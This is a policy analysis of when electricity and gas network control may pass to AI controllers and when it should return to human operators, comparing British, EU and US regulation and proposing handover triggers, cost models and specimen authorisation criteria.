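In a hypothetical case, the controller of the ten-substation power zone described earlier is allowed to relieve an overloaded line by curtailing wind and solar farms, using a battery or operating two busbar couplers. In April its supplier installs a model update that makes it slightly more likely to operate a coupler instead of curtailing. One evening a line rated at 50 megawatts carries 56. The old version would have curtailed a wind farm, but the updated one opens a coupler. This cuts the flow to 48 megawatts but leaves a town of 3,000 customers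 dependent on a single line. Four minutes later lightning trips that line, and the town loses power.

The controller stayed within its delegated scope. The company's engineers had not written the N-1 rule into that scope, because the old version rarely operated the couplers. After the coupler opened, the operator saw no alarm because every flow and voltage was back within its limits. The supplier changed the controller's behaviour but did not set its scope.

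A similar update in the gas district could make the controller start raising the pressure for the evening peak 20 minutes too late. The station would then supply 28 millibars instead of 32, and the far end would get 18 instead of 22. The delegation allows every setting and step the controller chose, but not the resulting pressure at the far end.

### Great Britain: the licence holder answers

Ofgem's guidance on AI, now in its second version, sets out good practice but is not law. If it conflicts with a statute or licence condition, the statute or condition prevails. Ofgem considers the existing rules adequate for AI. Yu's review and the government's vision, both from September 2026, are policy documents and do not change those rules.

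Existing rules make it fairly clear that the company is accountable. Using AI neither excuses nor mitigates a licence breach, for which Ofgem can fine the company up to 10% of its turnover and order it to compensate consumers. The company cannot outsource responsibility for safety to a supplier, though Ofgem expects contracts to state who bears which liability.

However, an outage is not automatically a breach, since lightning cuts off customers on well-run networks too. Ofgem would have to show that the company broke a specific obligation, such as a security standard required by its licence. Customers may get no compensation whether or not Ofgem finds a breach, because British households can usually claim a fixed payment only if the distribution company takes more than 12 hours to restore supply in normal weather. Here the operator could reconnect the town within minutes by closing the coupler.

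The contract determines how much the company can recover from the supplier. If the outage costs the company £60,000 and the contract caps the supplier's liability at the £20,000 annual fee, the company bears at least £40,000, even if the update was the sole cause.

Ofgem assumes that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". That is too sweeping for an optimiser such as NAZA but about right for a learned controller. Ofgem adds that it may be impossible to determine how uncertain an AI component is, so the system around it will probably contribute much of the overall reliability. This supports spending money on safety filters and mechanical protection, which engineers can test much more thoroughly.

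Ofgem recommends human oversight from the earliest stage and wants companies to teach operators how to recognise a misbehaving system and intervene. It also asks companies to consider that using AI may lead to a loss of skills. But its guidance contains no maximum failure rate, no minimum time for a person to respond, and no list of functions that people must keep. A company could follow it using either GridOptions, which only advises, or NAZA, which acts.

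The guidance is more useful for explaining an event. Ofgem expects change control and records that explain the basis of AI decisions in enough detail for others to review the inputs where necessary. In the example, if the company had kept the evening's measurements and the old version of the controller, investigators could run both versions on those measurements and see that only the new one opens the coupler. Without both, the supplier could plausibly claim that the update made no difference.

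Ofgem also runs the AI Reg Lab, in which energy companies discuss a real or hypothetical use of AI with its staff and independent experts. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* describes discussions of a customer chatbot and infrastructure planning, in which participants stressed audit trails and "kill-switches". The February 2026 session, summarised in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), concerned a generative AI system that fills gaps in old equipment records. Participants wanted authoritative data to be clearly distinguished from the system's inferences. This matters for control as well, because a safety filter that relies on an inferred line rating may allow a dangerous flow.

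Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports a lesson from the July 2026 session that "AI should support decisions, not make them". The session was about investment and capital allocation, not real-time control, so the lesson is not a British rejection of autonomous control. A company choosing where to build a substation has months to deliberate, while frequency support allows only seconds. The findings are also the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy.

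### The gas safety case

British gas companies face a stricter rule. Under the *Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996*, a company may not convey gas through a network until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, has accepted its safety case. The safety case describes how the company will manage the flow of gas safely and deal with emergencies. HSE's *Submitting gas transporter safety cases* explains that acceptance must be formal and that the company cannot treat silence as consent. Britain has no equivalent safety case for electricity networks.

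HSE would also have to accept a handover in advance if it made the safety case materially different. HSE's *A guide to the Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996 (as amended)* leaves the gas company to decide what is material, using criteria agreed with HSE, and offers advice in cases of doubt. The guide's main yardstick is how much more gas the company will convey, which a handover would not change. But the guide also mentions changes to procedures, computer systems and key personnel, and the contracting-out of key safety functions, and a handover could involve all of these.

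Handing over the compressors and valves of a transmission network would almost certainly be a material change to the safety case, which has to cover the training and competence of control-room operators. The district delegation is less clear. If a clock already adjusts the pressure and the mechanical valves stay in place, the company could argue that it has only improved how it chooses a setting. That argument would fail if the accepted safety case relied on a fixed, fairly high setting to keep the far end supplied. Asking HSE would be much less trouble for the company than a mistake that leaves homes without gas.

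The regulations handle small updates sensibly by requiring the company to consider the cumulative effect of all changes since HSE last accepted the safety case. The ten small updates in the earlier example would count as a single change of 22%. The company also has to review the whole safety case at least every three years. That interval suits pipes better than software, because a controller updated at Grid Mind's rate of twice a week would go through about 312 versions between reviews.

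Once HSE has accepted the safety case, failing to follow it is an offence. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and someone else broke a duty to cooperate. That duty covers organisations such as other gas transporters, gas shippers and storage operators, but not software suppliers. A company that broke its safety case because of a bad model update therefore probably could not use this defence.

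Another defence applies if a company departed from its safety case because following it would have been worse for health and safety, and there was no time to revise it. This should protect a company whose operator overrides the controller in an unforeseen emergency.

### The European Union: a high-risk safety component

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classifies as high-risk, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying gas or electricity. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight, and the network company has its own duties. The classification does not prohibit the system.

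Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a danger, preventing or limiting damage, triggering a safe stop, or supervising another system that does these things. A member state must also have designated the company using the system as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

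The power controller in the example would probably qualify because it keeps lines from overheating. An AI system that tunes protection relays probably would too, since it controls other equipment that performs a safety function. Software that only picks the cheapest power stations probably would not. The draft's only gas example is a predictive maintenance tool, which does not qualify because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. However, the draft does count a pressure sensor for drinking water, which suggests that an AI system controlling gas pressure could also qualify.

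The gas case is less certain because the Commission wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Mechanical relief and slam-shut valves might therefore take the district controller out of the high-risk category. That is reasonable if the danger is a burst main, but less so if it is loss of supply, because a slam-shut valve protects the district by cutting off its gas.

The Commission also states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within a high-risk category. A supplier cannot escape the rules by adding an approval button or splitting one system into several cooperating agents. Yet in the draft's road traffic examples, software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while software that analyses traffic without directly triggering changes is not. By analogy, NAZA would be high-risk if it counts as AI, and GridOptions might not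 be. A handover could therefore change a system's classification. If the Commission intends this, it should say so plainly in the final guidelines.

Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. It does not require a person to approve each action. The network company has to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

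The requirement for a safe state is hard to meet on a power network, and a stop button without a tested fallback mode would not satisfy it. When frequency support must act within 5 seconds, a person could stop the system after an event but could not reverse its actions in time. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the degree of autonomy and the context, so limits set in advance might be enough, but the wording does not make this clear.

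Under the Act, suppliers assess their own systems for this kind of infrastructure, so no public authority would normally have to approve the handover in the example. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The change that left the town on a single line, which made the system slightly more likely to open couplers, might well fall under this exception.

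The company would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The supplier would have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but an outage that an operator can fix in minutes probably would not count as irreversible. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions a right to an explanation but expressly excludes critical infrastructure, so the town's residents would have to rely on national energy law to find out what happened.

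The Act also does not give customers compensation. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software and its updates, but only compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data. A shop could not claim for an evening's lost sales under these rules, though a household might claim for an appliance that a faulty update destroyed.

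These high-risk duties do not apply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Systems already in service by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so a company that hands over control before that date may avoid Article 14 for years.

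The classification guidelines are also still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### The United States: rules written around people

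Congress made reliability standards for the high-voltage network mandatory after the 2003 blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, a federal regulator approves them, and penalties can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation. Transmission companies must staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. The standards also define an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so software cannot issue one in its own name.

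These rules do not forbid autonomous control. Automatic generation control has adjusted the output of American power stations for decades without a person approving each adjustment. The standards make the company responsible for a reliable network and require qualified people in the control room, but do not specify how many of the actions those people must take themselves.

In the example, the company could have complied with the standards and the town could still have lost power. Transmission companies must assess the network at least once every 30 minutes, including the effect of losing a component. The controller opened the coupler only four minutes before the lightning, so the next assessment might have come too late. That interval made more sense when people did most of the switching. A company with an automatic controller should run the assessment before every switching action.

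The NERC standard on remedial action schemes comes closer to authorising a handover. These schemes, the American term for special protection schemes, detect predetermined conditions and act automatically. Before a company puts a new or functionally modified scheme into service, the region's reliability coordinator, such as MISO, must review it, and the company must resolve any reliability problems found in the review. The ten-substation controller might qualify, because an overload on a named line is a predetermined condition, even though the controller's response is not predetermined. If it did qualify, the April update might have needed a review too. A controller that looks for problems nobody has specified has a greater need for review, but it would fit the definition less well.

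NERC published a white paper in 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It discusses how control rooms might use these tools and what could go wrong, but white papers create no obligations.

The main federal rule on gas control rooms is 49 CFR 192.631. Section 192.3 of the same regulations defines a controller as a qualified individual with "operational authority and accountability" for running the pipeline remotely. The control-room rule requires companies to write down what controllers may and must do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and to record when responsibility passes from one controller to another. It has no equivalent provision for passing responsibility to software.

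Several of its other requirements would be useful after a handover. At least once a year, companies must test their communication plan for operating the pipeline manually and check that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. They must also involve control-room staff before making significant changes to the pipeline's hydraulics or configuration. Small distributors, and transmission companies without compressor stations, are exempt from most of this.

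The rule applies to companies that have a controller working in a control room. Read literally, it would stop applying to a company that automated its network so completely that it had no controllers left. The rule was presumably written without that possibility in mind, and a regulator would probably resist such a reading, but it shows how heavily the rule depends on there being a human controller.

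In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries, including Britain, jointly issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance advises companies to keep people responsible for safety, design systems to fail safely, and find out from suppliers where their products contain AI. It warns against using language models for safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and mainly about security, so it would not determine who pays for an outage, though a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

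### Does autonomy leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it. Nobody can fully foresee what a learning machine will do, because nobody wrote the rule it follows. So for some outcomes, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

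The example seems to fit, since the operator and both groups of engineers can each blame someone else. The operator had four minutes and no alarm to show that the town depended on a single line. The supplier's engineers may never have heard of the town. The company's engineers set limits that worked with the version they had tested.

The usual reply is that the licensed company stays responsible because it agreed to supply the town and chose how to do it. The company need not have foreseen the events of this particular evening, just as employers answer for employees' mistakes that they could not have predicted. It knew that the supplier updated its models, and it could have run the new version in shadow operation or added the N-1 rule to the delegated scope. This reply is convincing for a single company with a single controller.

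Holding the company responsible leaves open who inside it should answer, and blame tends to fall on the operator at the screen. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The American gas regulations increase this risk by making accountability part of the definition of a controller. Ofgem wants boards to have ultimate oversight and suggests that companies consider appointing a person to oversee their use of AI, which at least directs attention towards senior management.

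A fairer division of accountability would follow the time budget. Operators should answer for an event only if they had a warning, enough time to act and a safe action available, which would clear the operator in the example. Whoever signed the delegation should answer for its limits, and whoever approved the update should answer for how it was tested.

The reply works less well when many companies are involved. The 250 batteries in the earlier example would each have passed a test, but together they made the flow unstable. No owner did anything wrong, and many owners of small batteries hold no licence. The network operator could fairly be held accountable for the result only if it could limit the batteries' combined response. If it could not, there is a gap in accountability, which would exist even if every battery followed a simple fixed rule.

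Compensating customers for an outage is easier than deciding who was to blame for it. Legislators could make the network company pay customers after any outage to which an automatic controller contributed, whether or not anyone was at fault. But those payments would not clarify who should have caught the problem.

### No threshold for handover

None of these rules sets a threshold for handover, such as a maximum failure rate, a minimum trial length or a minimum time for human response. The British gas regulations and the American standard on remedial action schemes can require prior approval, but neither specifies how much evidence an AI controller would need. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but sets no minimum accuracy. The American gas rule requires enough time to react to alarms, but does not specify how much.

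Two companies could therefore hand over the same function, one after 30 clean system-years and the other after six months, and both could comply. Ofgem defends its focus on outcomes on the grounds that prescriptive rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult for a technology that changes so quickly. That is a fair objection to rules about how to build a controller, but it applies much less to a limit on results, such as no more than one harmful event in ten years, because the same limit would apply to an optimiser, a neural network or a person. Without such a limit, the company that saves money from a handover also decides how much evidence is enough to justify it.

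## When control should pass to the AI system and when it should return

No law sets a threshold for handover, so a company has to write its own conditions for giving control to an AI system and for taking it back. An authorisation trigger is a condition on evidence, such as 30 system-years without a harmful event, that allows the company to widen the AI system's delegated scope or requires the company to narrow it. A live trigger is a condition in the network or control room, such as a second line going out of service, that passes control to or from the AI system during operation. Managers might review authorisation triggers once a year, while software checks live triggers every few seconds.

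Authorising an AI system for a function is a separate decision from transferring control to it at a given moment. The AI controller of a ten-substation zone may have passed every trial and still have to give up control tonight because two lines are out. Elsewhere, an operator with 40 unread alarms may badly need help when the only AI tool available has spent just six weeks in shadow operation. The operator's need is not evidence that the tool works. The control software should therefore block the live transfer of any function the AI is not authorised to perform, because a tired operator at three in the morning is in a poor position to refuse it.

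### Taking control back

Both triggers need a condition for returning control to human operators. Without one, a controller that took over in calm weather would still be in charge when a storm pushed the network outside its operating envelope, and an authorisation would remain in force after the network had gradually changed so much that the evidence for it no longer applied.

The threshold for returning control should also differ from the threshold for handing it over. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might switch the heating on at 19 and off at 21, because switching at exactly 20 would turn it on and off constantly. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. It matters more in a control room, where each transfer is a chance for a mistake. If control changed hands every ten minutes through an eight-hour night, operators would take over 24 times. If they mishandled 1% of takeovers, the chance of at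 least one mistake that night would be about 21%.

The gap between the takeover and return thresholds is hard to choose because a transfer often changes the quantity that triggered it. Suppose an AI system takes over a zone when the operator has more than 10 open alarms. The operator has 12, of which 7 come from that zone, so the transfer leaves 5. If control returned at 10 or fewer, it would return immediately and bring the 7 alarms back. Lowering the return threshold to 4 would only delay this until the operator cleared one more alarm, when the zone would return and raise the total to 11. The return rule has to be based on the operator's alarms plus those that would come back with the zone, and control should return only when that total is comfortably below 10.

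The gas district has the same problem with pressure. At half of peak flow, the station supplies 24.5 millibars and the far end receives 22. If the station reverts to 32 millibars whenever the far end falls below 22.5, and the AI system may resume control above 24, the two will keep alternating. Reverting raises the far end to 29.5, so the AI system resumes, lowers the pressure and loses control again. Flow is a better trigger because it depends on how much gas customers burn and hardly at all on who sets the pressure. The AI system could give up control above 70% of the winter peak flow and resume only after the flow has stayed below 60% for an hour.

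The AI system should give up control quickly and regain it slowly. Because software can release control faster than an operator can take over, the fallback mode usually has to run the network until the operator is ready.

Withdrawing an authorisation requires a different calculation. Suppose the limit is one harmful event in ten years per zone, and a controller runs in 50 zones. If its true rate is one event in 20 years per zone, half the limit, it will still cause an average of 2.5 events a year across all zones. A rule that withdrew authorisation after a single event would nearly always remove this controller within a year. If the rule required six events in a year, the controller would lose its authorisation in about 4% of years, while one with twice the permitted rate would lose it in about 93%. These figures assume that events are independent. A shared software error would break that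 assumption, so the company should suspend the controller after any harmful event until it knows whether the other zones have the same fault.

Taking control back from the AI system also gets harder the longer the system has had it. If a control room shrinks from ten operators to six after a handover, it no longer has enough people to take the work back. The network may by then be running at flows that are safe only under the AI system's control. The company should therefore let the authorisation lapse when it no longer has enough trained operators to run the network without the AI system.

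### Research on adaptive automation

Psychologists and engineers have studied live triggers for decades as part of adaptive automation, which changes how work is divided between person and machine during operation. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues described four triggers for aircraft: a critical event, a drop in the pilot's performance, physiological signs such as heart rate, or a model that predicts workload. Each has a weakness in a control room. A critical event may trigger a transfer when the operator is coping well. A drop in performance appears only after the operator has begun to make mistakes. Physiological signs vary for many reasons besides workload, and staff may reasonably object to wearing sensors.

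Adaptive automation can also keep people alert. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people in a flight simulation supervised an automated system that monitored the engines. Those who got the task back for ten minutes in the middle of the session later caught more of the automation's failures than those who never did. A network company could similarly return a zone to its operators for one calm shift a month, which would also test the return procedure. However, results from a few minutes in a simple simulation may not carry over to months in a control room.

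The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki used probability theory to examine who should decide whether to abandon a take-off after an engine warning. Below a certain speed the aircraft can still stop on the runway, and above it the pilot should continue. The pilot needs time to judge whether the warning is false. Inagaki found that neither the pilot nor the computer should have authority throughout the take-off. The pilot should decide if the warning comes well before that speed, but the computer should decide if it comes just before, because the pilot cannot respond in time.

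A power controller could follow the same principle, proposing an action to the operator when a line will trip in five minutes and acting by itself when a line will trip in 90 seconds. This approach is vulnerable to errors in estimating the time left. If the controller estimates three minutes when only two remain, it will wait for an operator who cannot act in time.

Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh also proposed adding a level 6.5 to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it. The person cannot veto the action but is less likely to be surprised by it. This level suits a gas controller well, because the operator has hours to notice a bad pattern in the announced setting changes. For frequency support, the announcement would be useful only as a record.

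### Six candidate rules

A fixed failure rate is the simplest rule. It applies equally to an optimiser, a neural network and a person, and anyone can check it against the record. It works best when failures are numerous and similar, but it doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Suppose a power controller and a gas controller each cut off 3,000 homes once in ten years. If the power operator reconnects the homes in 15 minutes, customers lose 750 hours of supply in total. If 30 gas engineers can each restore 20 homes a day, the work takes five days and the average home waits about 60 hours, which makes 180,000 hours in total. By this measure, the gas failure does 240 times as much harm at the same failure rate.

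Requiring the AI system to outperform operators seems fairer, because refusing a better controller would also harm customers. But comparing only averages can mislead. Suppose operators fail in 3% of events in any weather, while the AI system fails in 1% on ordinary days and 40% in storms. If 2% of events occur in storms, the AI system's average failure rate is 1.78%, so it passes the test despite being dangerous in storms. A live trigger that returns control to operators before a storm would reduce the combined average to 1.04%, lower than either achieves alone. The company also has to set the benchmark using the operators' failure rate before the handover, since their skills may fade afterwards and make the AI system look better than it is.

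Requiring human approval makes little sense when people have too little time to act, as in frequency support. That is a reason to automate, but not necessarily with AI, since a fixed rule could have switched the Spanish reactors in time. When time is that short, nobody can correct an AI system's mistakes as they happen, so a company should demand more evidence for a function that must act within five seconds than for one that has two hours.

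Operator overload is a good reason to transfer routine work to the AI system. While a gas operator deals with a ruptured transmission pipe, the AI system could adjust the pressure in districts that the rupture does not affect. But the events that overload operators also tend to push the network outside the AI system's operating envelope. If a storm takes out two lines in the ten-substation zone, the AI system would gain control of the zone under the overload rule and lose it under the envelope rule. The envelope rule must take precedence, so the operator should keep the damaged zone and hand over quieter ones.

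An AI system's own confidence can help determine when an operator should take over, provided the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and passes the 100 it is least sure about to an operator. If those 100 include 40 of the errors, the error rate on the rest falls from 5% to 1.1%. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, they include about 5 errors, the error rate on the rest stays at 5%, and the operator has 100 more decisions to make. Even a controller whose confidence is usually reliable may be confident and wrong every time it reads a stuck pressure sensor. Low confidence should therefore be enough to return control to the operator, but giving the AI control should always require more than high confidence.

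Categorical bans work best where an action is easy to define and the AI system never needs it, such as changing a relief valve's setting or editing its own safety filter. They work less well for actions that are usually bad but occasionally necessary. Suppose a company bans its AI system from disconnecting customers. If a line is about to trip and black out 100,000 homes, and disconnecting 2,000 would prevent it, the ban leaves 98,000 homes without power unnecessarily. The company might still keep the ban, because choosing whom to cut off raises questions of fairness, but then it needs a fixed rule for that emergency.

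### The expected cost of each choice

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing expected costs. In each period, a problem occurs with probability p. The controller misses it with probability m, at a cost M. If there is no problem, the controller acts needlessly with probability f, at a cost F. The expected cost per period is:

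> p · m · M + (1 − p) · f · F

Because most periods are normal, the cost of needless actions can determine whether the operators or the AI system should have control. Suppose an overload occurs in one five-minute period in 1,000, and missing it costs £50,000. Suppose also that operators miss 10% of overloads and act needlessly in 0.01% of normal periods, while an AI system misses 1% and acts needlessly in 0.5%. If a needless action costs £500, the expected cost per period is about £3 for the AI system and £5 for the operators. If it costs £1,000, the expected cost is about £5.50 for the AI system and £5.10 for the operators, so the operators become the better choice.

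The formula assigns the same loss to every miss, but some failures on a network spread. The calculation here ignores needless actions and uses C for the loss from one ordinary failure. Operators act in time in 90% of events and make an error in 2% of those. Their expected loss per event is 0.118C, of which 0.1C comes from acting too late and 0.018C from errors. An AI system that always acts in time but errs in 5% of events has an expected loss of 0.05C, less than half the operators' loss.

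Now suppose that 2% of the AI system's errors spread to other areas, at an added cost of 100C each. This adds 0.05 × 0.02 × 100C = 0.1C to the system's expected cost, raising it from 0.05C to 0.15C, and the operators become the better choice. The table shows how sensitive the result is.

| Assumption | Operators | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| No failures spread | 0.118C | 0.05C |
| 2% of the AI system's errors spread | 0.118C | 0.15C |
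| The same, but the AI system errs in 4% of events | 0.118C | 0.12C |
| The AI system errs in 5% of events, but only 1% of its errors spread | 0.118C | 0.10C |
| 2% of the AI system's errors and 0.5% of the operators' failures spread | 0.177C | 0.15C |

The last row matters because operators' failures can also spread, as in the 2003 blackout. If even 0.3% of them do, the AI system again does slightly better than operators. Arguing against the AI system therefore requires evidence that its errors spread more readily than people's. This is plausible where many zones run the same software, but nobody has measured the difference.

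Trials are least able to measure how often the AI system's errors spread, because this is rare. If the zone has 50 such events a year, four years of trials would produce about 10 AI errors and about 24 operator failures, which is probably enough to tell the two apart. But operators become the better choice if more than about 1.4% of the AI system's errors spread, or one event in about 1,470. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is lower would take about 4,400 events without a spreading failure, or 88 years. Energy Systems Catapult gives no frequency for the feedback loops it warns of. Simulation can help only if it includes the neighbouring areas and their controllers.

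A company can reduce its dependence on this unknown figure by containing failures. In the table, halving the share of errors that spread makes the AI system the better choice, while cutting its errors by a fifth is not quite enough. Running different software in neighbouring zones or capping each action more tightly may therefore help more than a more accurate model. The company should also consider conventional automation as a third option. A fixed rule that failed in 8% of events, but whose failures never spread, would have an expected cost of 0.08C, less than either the operators or the AI system in the second row.

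Expected cost is only one criterion for deciding whether the operator or the AI should have control. It treats one blackout costing 100C as equal to 100 local outages costing C each. Many people would consider the blackout worse, because hospitals, telephones and water pumps may fail at the same time. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria, but no experiment can determine how much extra weight a large blackout deserves.

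### Who has proposed criteria

In its vision for AI in energy, the UK government asks how to "stage autonomy safely". It lists staged deployment, shadow operation and progressive transfer of responsibility as key considerations, and wants systems to be able to revert to less autonomous modes. These are sensible headings for a set of triggers, but the government gives no numbers for them.

The vision also describes how control could shift without anyone authorising it. Private firms may adopt AI faster than network operators, so a large aggregator (a company that manages many customers' batteries and appliances together) could gain real-time influence over the network. A network company's own authorisation triggers would not cover this, and it would have to write similar conditions into its agreements with aggregators.

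Lucy Yu's independent review for the British government, *The Grid We Need Now*, appeared on the same day in September 2026. Yu recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy, and Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) also reports a proposal for a national centre to help test AI tools and bring them into use. The review proposes that assessments of the likelihood and impact of disruptions should guide grid operation by 2035 and planning by 2036. These targets do not cover when an AI system may act alone.

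Risk-based operation would still change live triggers. The N-1 rule limits the two parallel lines to 100 megawatts in total. Suppose carrying 120 would save £1,600 an hour in redispatch, and losing a line at that flow would cause an outage costing £1 million. The extra flow is worth the risk if the chance of losing a line is below 0.16% an hour. That chance might be 0.01% on a calm day and 0.5% in a storm, so a live trigger could follow the weather forecast. Today's rule is based on the assumption that any line may fail at any time. The change could save a lot of money, but it depends on a reliable estimate of a small probability and on someone deciding that avoiding the outage is worth £1 million.

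In June 2026, Yu warned that autonomy without appropriate safety and assurance frameworks introduces new risks. Her interim plan suggests training AI models on records of real operations and on simulated emergencies, including the Iberian blackout, to create the "world's most experienced control room operator". Such a system might well pass a test comparing its performance with that of human operators, but much of its training would be only as realistic as the simulator.

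By early October 2026, the British government had not published its AI for Clean Energy Strategy, which is supposed to respond to the review. According to the technology trade association techUK, the government planned to publish it in autumn 2026. In *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*, energy minister Martin McCluskey said on 8 September that it would come "next year". The government has asked the right question, but companies will have no official answer until the strategy is published.

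In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO* is a self-assessment tool that helps grid operators judge whether they are ready to adopt AI. It is more quantitative than the British documents. A company rates its own capabilities from 1 to 5 and calculates a risk score from 1 to 45, using nine categories of consequence that include safety, continuity of service and damage to equipment. Applications with more serious consequences need stricter safeguards, such as fail-safe designs, redundancy and manual overrides.

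These scores measure readiness and risk, so a company cannot use a score of 20 to decide whether its operators may stop approving each action. COGNITO's questionnaire asks whether the company has defined its own thresholds for going ahead with a project. It also asks for baseline measurements of current performance, which the company needs to compare the AI with its operators. These questions are useful, particularly for a small utility, but two companies could answer them all and choose very different thresholds.

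The International Society of Automation, a professional body, uses the phrase "bright-line criteria". A bright line is a boundary that leaves almost no room for interpretation, though its placement still needs to be justified. One example is "The AI system may not change relief-valve settings", which an engineer can check by listing the commands that the valve accepts. "The AI system may not make safety-critical decisions" is too vague to be a bright line, because engineers could disagree about whether opening a busbar coupler is safety-critical.

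The consultancies DNV and Frontier Economics have also made submissions. Both could earn money from rules that require more assessment, because DNV sells testing and certification and Frontier Economics sells economic advice to energy companies and regulators. Their arguments may still be sound, but a regulator should ask for evidence that each extra assessment would prevent failures.

Gas gets little attention in the official work. The UK government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), which set Yu's terms of reference, mentions autonomous grids but concerns electricity. The vision covers energy more broadly, but its examples of autonomous operation involve wind farms, batteries and electric vehicles. COGNITO is also for electricity companies. A gas company therefore has to adapt triggers written for electricity networks, where time budgets are much shorter and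 supply can be restored much faster.

### A specimen for power and one for gas

The following specimen is illustrative, and its figures are invented. "Harmful event" means an error by the AI system that cuts off customers.

| Entry | Power: curtailing wind and solar farms in the ten-substation zone | Gas: setting the district's pressure in summer | What can settle the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of harmful events | Once in 10 years per zone | Once in 100 summers per district | Public judgement |
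| Confidence required | 95% | 95% | Public judgement |
| Clean record required | 30 zone-years | 300 district-summers | Arithmetic, from the two rows above |
| Scope while building that record | Up to 5 megawatts of curtailment | Pressure at most 2 millibars below the fixed setting | Evidence about the worst an error could do |
| Scope after authorisation | Up to 40 megawatts | 24 to 32 millibars | Evidence |
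| AI system may take control | For 15 minutes, measurements have been less than 10 seconds old, at most one line has been out, and no crew has been at work | For an hour, flow has been below 60% of the winter peak, both sensors have agreed, and no crew has been at work | Evidence |
| AI system must give up control | Any of those conditions fails, or a correction has less than half its expected effect | Flow exceeds 70% of the winter peak, the sensors disagree, or a crew starts work | Evidence |
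| Control passes to | A fixed rule that keeps existing curtailment and adds more if a line is overloaded, then the operator | The fixed setting of 32 millibars, then the operator | Evidence from tests of the fallback mode |
| Suspension | After one harmful event, until the company finds the cause | The same | Public judgement, informed by evidence |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the layout changes | On 30 September | Evidence about drift |

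A smaller initial scope lets the AI system build a record of live operation, which it could not do if it needed 30 years of that record before it could operate. With a cap of 5 megawatts, an error would mostly waste a little wind energy, so the company can reasonably start based on simulation and shadow operation. However, a clean record at 5 megawatts is weaker evidence of how the system would perform at 40, so the company should raise the cap in several steps.

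Engineers can fill in many of the other entries. They can feed the power controller increasingly old measurements in a simulator and find the age at which its corrections begin to fail. For gas, they can calculate that the pressure drops about 4.9 millibars along the main at 70% of peak flow, so the station has to supply about 26.9 millibars. They can then check whether the fallback mode raises the pressure in time if demand keeps growing. A year of records would show how often each live trigger would have moved control, and whether the gaps are wide enough.

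Deciding how often a town may acceptably lose its gas requires a judgement that testing cannot supply, but public bodies have made comparable ones. Britain's reliability standard for electricity accepts an expected three hours a year in which supply would fall short of demand if no emergency measures were taken. Gas transporters must plan for a level of daily demand expected in only one winter in 20. HSE has suggested that members of the public should not normally have to tolerate a risk of death from a workplace hazard above one in 10,000 a year. These figures cannot be used directly as limits for an AI controller, but they show that public bodies can state a tolerable risk as a number.

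If the acceptable failure rate is once in 100 summers, 100 similar gas districts would need three summers to build the required record. If it is once in 20 summers, they would finish within one summer. The company would then start saving gas two years earlier, but households in those districts would bear the extra risk, so the company should not choose that rate.
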